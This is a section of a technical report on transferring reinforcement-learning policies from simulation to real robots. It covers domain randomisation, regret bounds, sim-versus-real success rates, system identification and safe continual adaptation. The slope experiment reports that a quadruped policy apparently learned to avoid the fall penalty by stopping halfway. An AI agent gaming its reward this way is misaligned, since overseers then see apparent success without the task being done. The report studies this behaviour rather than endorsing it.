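How much an agent's training transfers also depends on what changes between environments. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small search agents in a fictional world and tested them in other fictional worlds of the same size that had no facts in common with it. The agents did as well in the new worlds as in the training world, because the task was the same and only the facts differed. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) tested larger changes with a 35-billion-parameter model. The model's average score rose by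 0.63 on new families of optimisation problems, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of environments that changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the agent could investigate.

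## Evidence from robots trained in simulation

In almost all the experiments so far, the source and target were both computer programs, and researchers chose how they differed. DARLA's test on a real Jaco arm was an exception. When a policy trained in a simulator works on a physical robot, it has coped with differences that researchers did not choose and do not fully know.

### What differs between a simulator and a robot

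*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) list the differences between simulation and reality, which can affect every part of the MDP.

| Part of the MDP | In the simulator | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | clean images, simple random noise | lens distortion, noise that varies with motion and temperature |
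| Actions | instant, exact motor response | lag, dead zones, hidden filters, late or lost messages |
| Transitions | rigid bodies, simplified contact and friction | bending, slipping, wear, falling battery voltage |
| Rewards | exact positions and collisions | sensor estimates, or no reward signal at all |

Delays also change what the state must include. If a motor takes 50 milliseconds to respond, the robot's next position depends on commands the policy has already sent, so the robot's present position and speed alone no longer satisfy the Markov property.

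A difference in the measured reward does not change how a fixed policy behaves, but it matters if the robot keeps learning. The simulated reward may also be wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the absolute value of the generalisation gap. They define the aim of transfer as minimising the performance gap. Most studies, however, report the success rate on the robot, which is a form of target return, and target regret usually remains unknown.

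### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is one of the most widely used ways to prepare a policy for these differences. It has four steps:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary, and a range for each, such as friction between 0.6 and 1.0.
2. At the start of each training episode, draw a random value for every parameter and run the episode with those values.
3. Train a single policy to maximise its average return over all these episodes.
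4. Run the policy on the robot.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the network may process real images as one more variation.

Domain randomisation replaces the single source MDP with a contextual MDP whose context is the list of simulator parameters. If the parameter ranges used in training contain the robot's true values, the policy has to interpolate rather than extrapolate. Domain randomisation maximises the average return across environments, whereas a robust MDP optimises for the worst environment in a set.

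In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for a four-legged robot, varying masses, limb lengths and centres of mass for both. They kept the friction coefficient at 1.0 for the first policy and varied it between 0.6 and 1.0 for the second. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the first policy and in none with the second. This difference could be due to chance, since all three falls would happen with the first policy about one time in ten if the policies were equally good.

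The results on a slope were clearer. In a facility that imitates lunar terrain, a policy trained without any randomisation did about as well as the others on flat ground, but fell in 9 of 10 trials on the side of an incline. The policy trained with varied friction, also trained without slopes, fell in some trials and crossed in others. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed or stopped halfway and stood still, which a count of falls alone would not show. Naik and colleagues suggest that it had learned in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping.

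### When randomisation limits regret

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of M MDPs, one of which is the real environment. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set. Their "sim-to-real gap" is what this report calls target regret.

Suppose some policy has a regret of at most C in each of the M MDPs. The domain randomisation policy has the lowest average regret of all policies, so its average is also at most C and its M regrets add up to at most MC. None of them is negative, so its regret on the robot is at most MC. The rest of the proof constructs a policy with low regret in every MDP. This policy has to learn from experience how its environment behaves.

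The bridge example shows why this requires memory. Suppose the agent makes the same choice 1,000 times in one episode, and the source and target are equally likely in training. The memoryless policy with the best average return always takes the bridge, and its regret in the target is 2,000. No memoryless policy can keep its regret below 1,111 in both environments. A policy with memory can cross the bridge 20 times and then switch to the detour unless at least 16 crossings succeeded. Its regret is about 52 in the target and 6 in the source. These add up to 58, so the domain randomisation policy, if it has memory, has a regret of at most 58 in either environment.

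For episodes of H steps with rewards of up to 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order of

D × √(M³ H log(MH)).

D is an upper limit on the expected number of steps the quickest route takes from any state to any other. The regret per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If every two MDPs in the set differ clearly in at least one state and action, the total regret grows only as a power of log H. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every policy's regret is at least of order √(DMH).

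A finite D means that the robot can recover from any mistake. Without this condition, the regret can grow in proportion to H, because a robot that has fallen off a ledge cannot try something else. The bound is also loose. If we ignore the constant factor, then with ten simulators and D = 10 it falls below the highest possible return only after about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 steps a second.

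Simulators used in practice have continuous parameters, so the set of possible simulators is infinite. The theorem then requires the policy's return to change smoothly near the real environment, and the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to that environment. If ten parameters each have an independent 10% chance of landing close to the robot's value, that probability is one in ten billion. Widening the parameter ranges makes them more likely to include the robot's values, but a smaller share of training episodes then resembles the robot.

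The real environment must also belong to the set of simulated environments. If the simulator treats a soft object as rigid, no choice of parameters will make it accurate. *SPiDR* (2025) points out that even with suitable parameter ranges, a policy that is safe on average across simulators may be unsafe on the robot.

The memory is often a network that summarises the robot's recent motion. Rapid motor adaptation, for example, trains such a network in simulation to infer a summary of properties like mass and friction. Xu and colleagues object that a heavier load and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration, so the policy needs an estimate of that effect, not of its cause. They tested their alternative only on simulated robots.

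### Success rates in simulation and on the robot

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that also accepts images, to control robot arms. At each turn, the model receives camera images and the arms' positions, reasons in text, and outputs a change in each gripper's position and angle. Standard control software then moves the joints, so different robots can use the same kind of action. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning in two simulators, without demonstrations or data from real robots. They then tested it on a two-armed robot that was not in either simulator.

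The model picked up the requested object in 12 of 20 trials and pushed three blocks into line in 6 of 10. Before training in simulation, it had failed all 30 trials, so the training clearly helped. Its success rates in simulation were 71.2% for picking up and 78.8% for aligning, but there were too few real trials to show that the real tasks were harder. If the real trials were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 39% to 78% for picking up and 31% to 83% for aligning.

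The choice of tasks also matters, because the model had practised these two in the second simulator, RoboDojo. On RoboDojo's full benchmark of 42 tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 540 simulated episodes, 15 of them on the two practised tasks. Most of the failures came from long tasks that exceeded the limit on how much text and how many images the model can process.

Two other systems went from simulation to real robots without further training, although neither used reinforcement learning. *RESET* (2026) improves control programs in simulation and runs them unchanged on four robots. *SimRetract* (2026) learns from simulated demonstrations to take a surgical retractor from a surgeon's hand.

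| System | Real trials | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, picking up | 20 | 71% | 60% |
| Tang and colleagues, aligning blocks | 10 | 79% | 60% |
| *RESET*, xTrainer | 80 | 97% | 91% |
| *RESET*, dual-arm Franka | 80 | 96% | 95% |
| *RESET*, ARX LIFT2 | 80 | 80% | 76% |
| *RESET*, Unitree G1 humanoid | 40 | 84% | 33% |
| *SimRetract*, grasping | 50 | 94% | 90% |

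The humanoid did better than the ARX LIFT2 in simulation but far worse in reality. For two of the other robots, the *RESET* researchers recreated the object layout of each real trial in simulation and ran the same program again. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials for the xTrainer and 90% for the ARX LIFT2. The ARX LIFT2 result is better evidence that the simulator predicts real outcomes, because the xTrainer nearly always succeeded. Its simulated and real outcomes would match about 89% of the time even if they were unrelated, compared with about 66% for the ARX LIFT2.

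A system can also score well in simulation despite a design flaw that causes failures in the real world. *SimRetract* compared eight versions of its system, which succeeded in 80% to 96% of simulated grasps but 22% to 90% of real ones. Removing a mask that marks the instrument in the camera image lowered the success rate from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% in real grasps.

Published success rates come from policies that researchers chose to test on a robot and report. Nobody knows how many others failed, so these rates do not show how often transfer from simulation works in general.

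### Using data from the robot

In system identification, engineers record the robot's movements, replay the same commands in simulation, and adjust simulator parameters such as friction, mass and delay until the simulated movements match. If no values fit, they can train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a method that combines identification and randomisation by fitting a distribution over simulator parameters to recorded transitions, then training a policy on simulators drawn from that distribution. They prove that the distribution narrows to the robot's true parameters as the data grow, provided that some setting of the simulator reproduces the robot exactly and the data distinguish this setting from every other. Recordings of a robot standing still may not meet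 the second condition, because they contain little information about how its feet slide.

Tuning the simulator makes the term "zero-shot" ambiguous. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a procedure that ends with testing the policy on the robot, adjusting the simulator and retraining. The final policy may never have trained on robot data, but its designers used results from the target to adjust the source.

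The policy can also continue learning on the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real-world training runs with an arm, a four-legged robot and a toy-sized race car. The runs showed that simply continuing to train can destroy what the policy learned in simulation. The critic, which estimates the value of actions, overrates some of them under the real dynamics. The policy then favours those actions, which take the robot into states where the critic is even less accurate.

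One remedy keeps simulated experience in the training data and updates the critic many times before each policy update. If each critic update removes 1% of the remaining error, 100 updates reduce the error affecting the next policy update to about 37% of its initial value.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add two safeguards. One is a separate critic for safety costs, such as reaching a joint limit. When the expected cost is too high, training reduces it before pursuing reward. The other is a penalty on changes to the network's most important weights:

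(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (ρᵢ − ρ̃ᵢ)².

Here ρ̃ᵢ is a weight's value after training in simulation, ρᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ measures how sensitive the policy's choices in simulation were to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one experiment, an industrial arm learned to reach four targets in a heavily randomised simulator, then practised on the real hardware for 100 episodes per target. The simulator gave exact rewards, but rewards on the real arm could be noisy or late. When trained on reward alone, the arm sped up, overshot the targets and reached its joint limits. With only a safety critic, it did much better on the target it had just practised than on the others.

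Only the version with both safeguards improved on the original policy's combined score for reward and safety across all four targets. But it adapted more slowly, and some of its safety came from moving slowly or staying away from a target near a joint limit. The method also assumes that the real arm's properties lie within the randomised ranges, and it cannot detect when they do not.

In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box without hitting the stand beneath it. The policy from simulation succeeded in 20% of real attempts. After 100 practice episodes with the box in one position, it succeeded in 60%, and the average collision penalty fell to zero. These are averages over five training runs, and every success rate in the comparison is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if each run had one test grasp. The improvement may therefore be only two extra grasps. If the rates are accurate,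 the original policy's regret was at least 40 percentage points, because a success rate of at least 60% was achievable.
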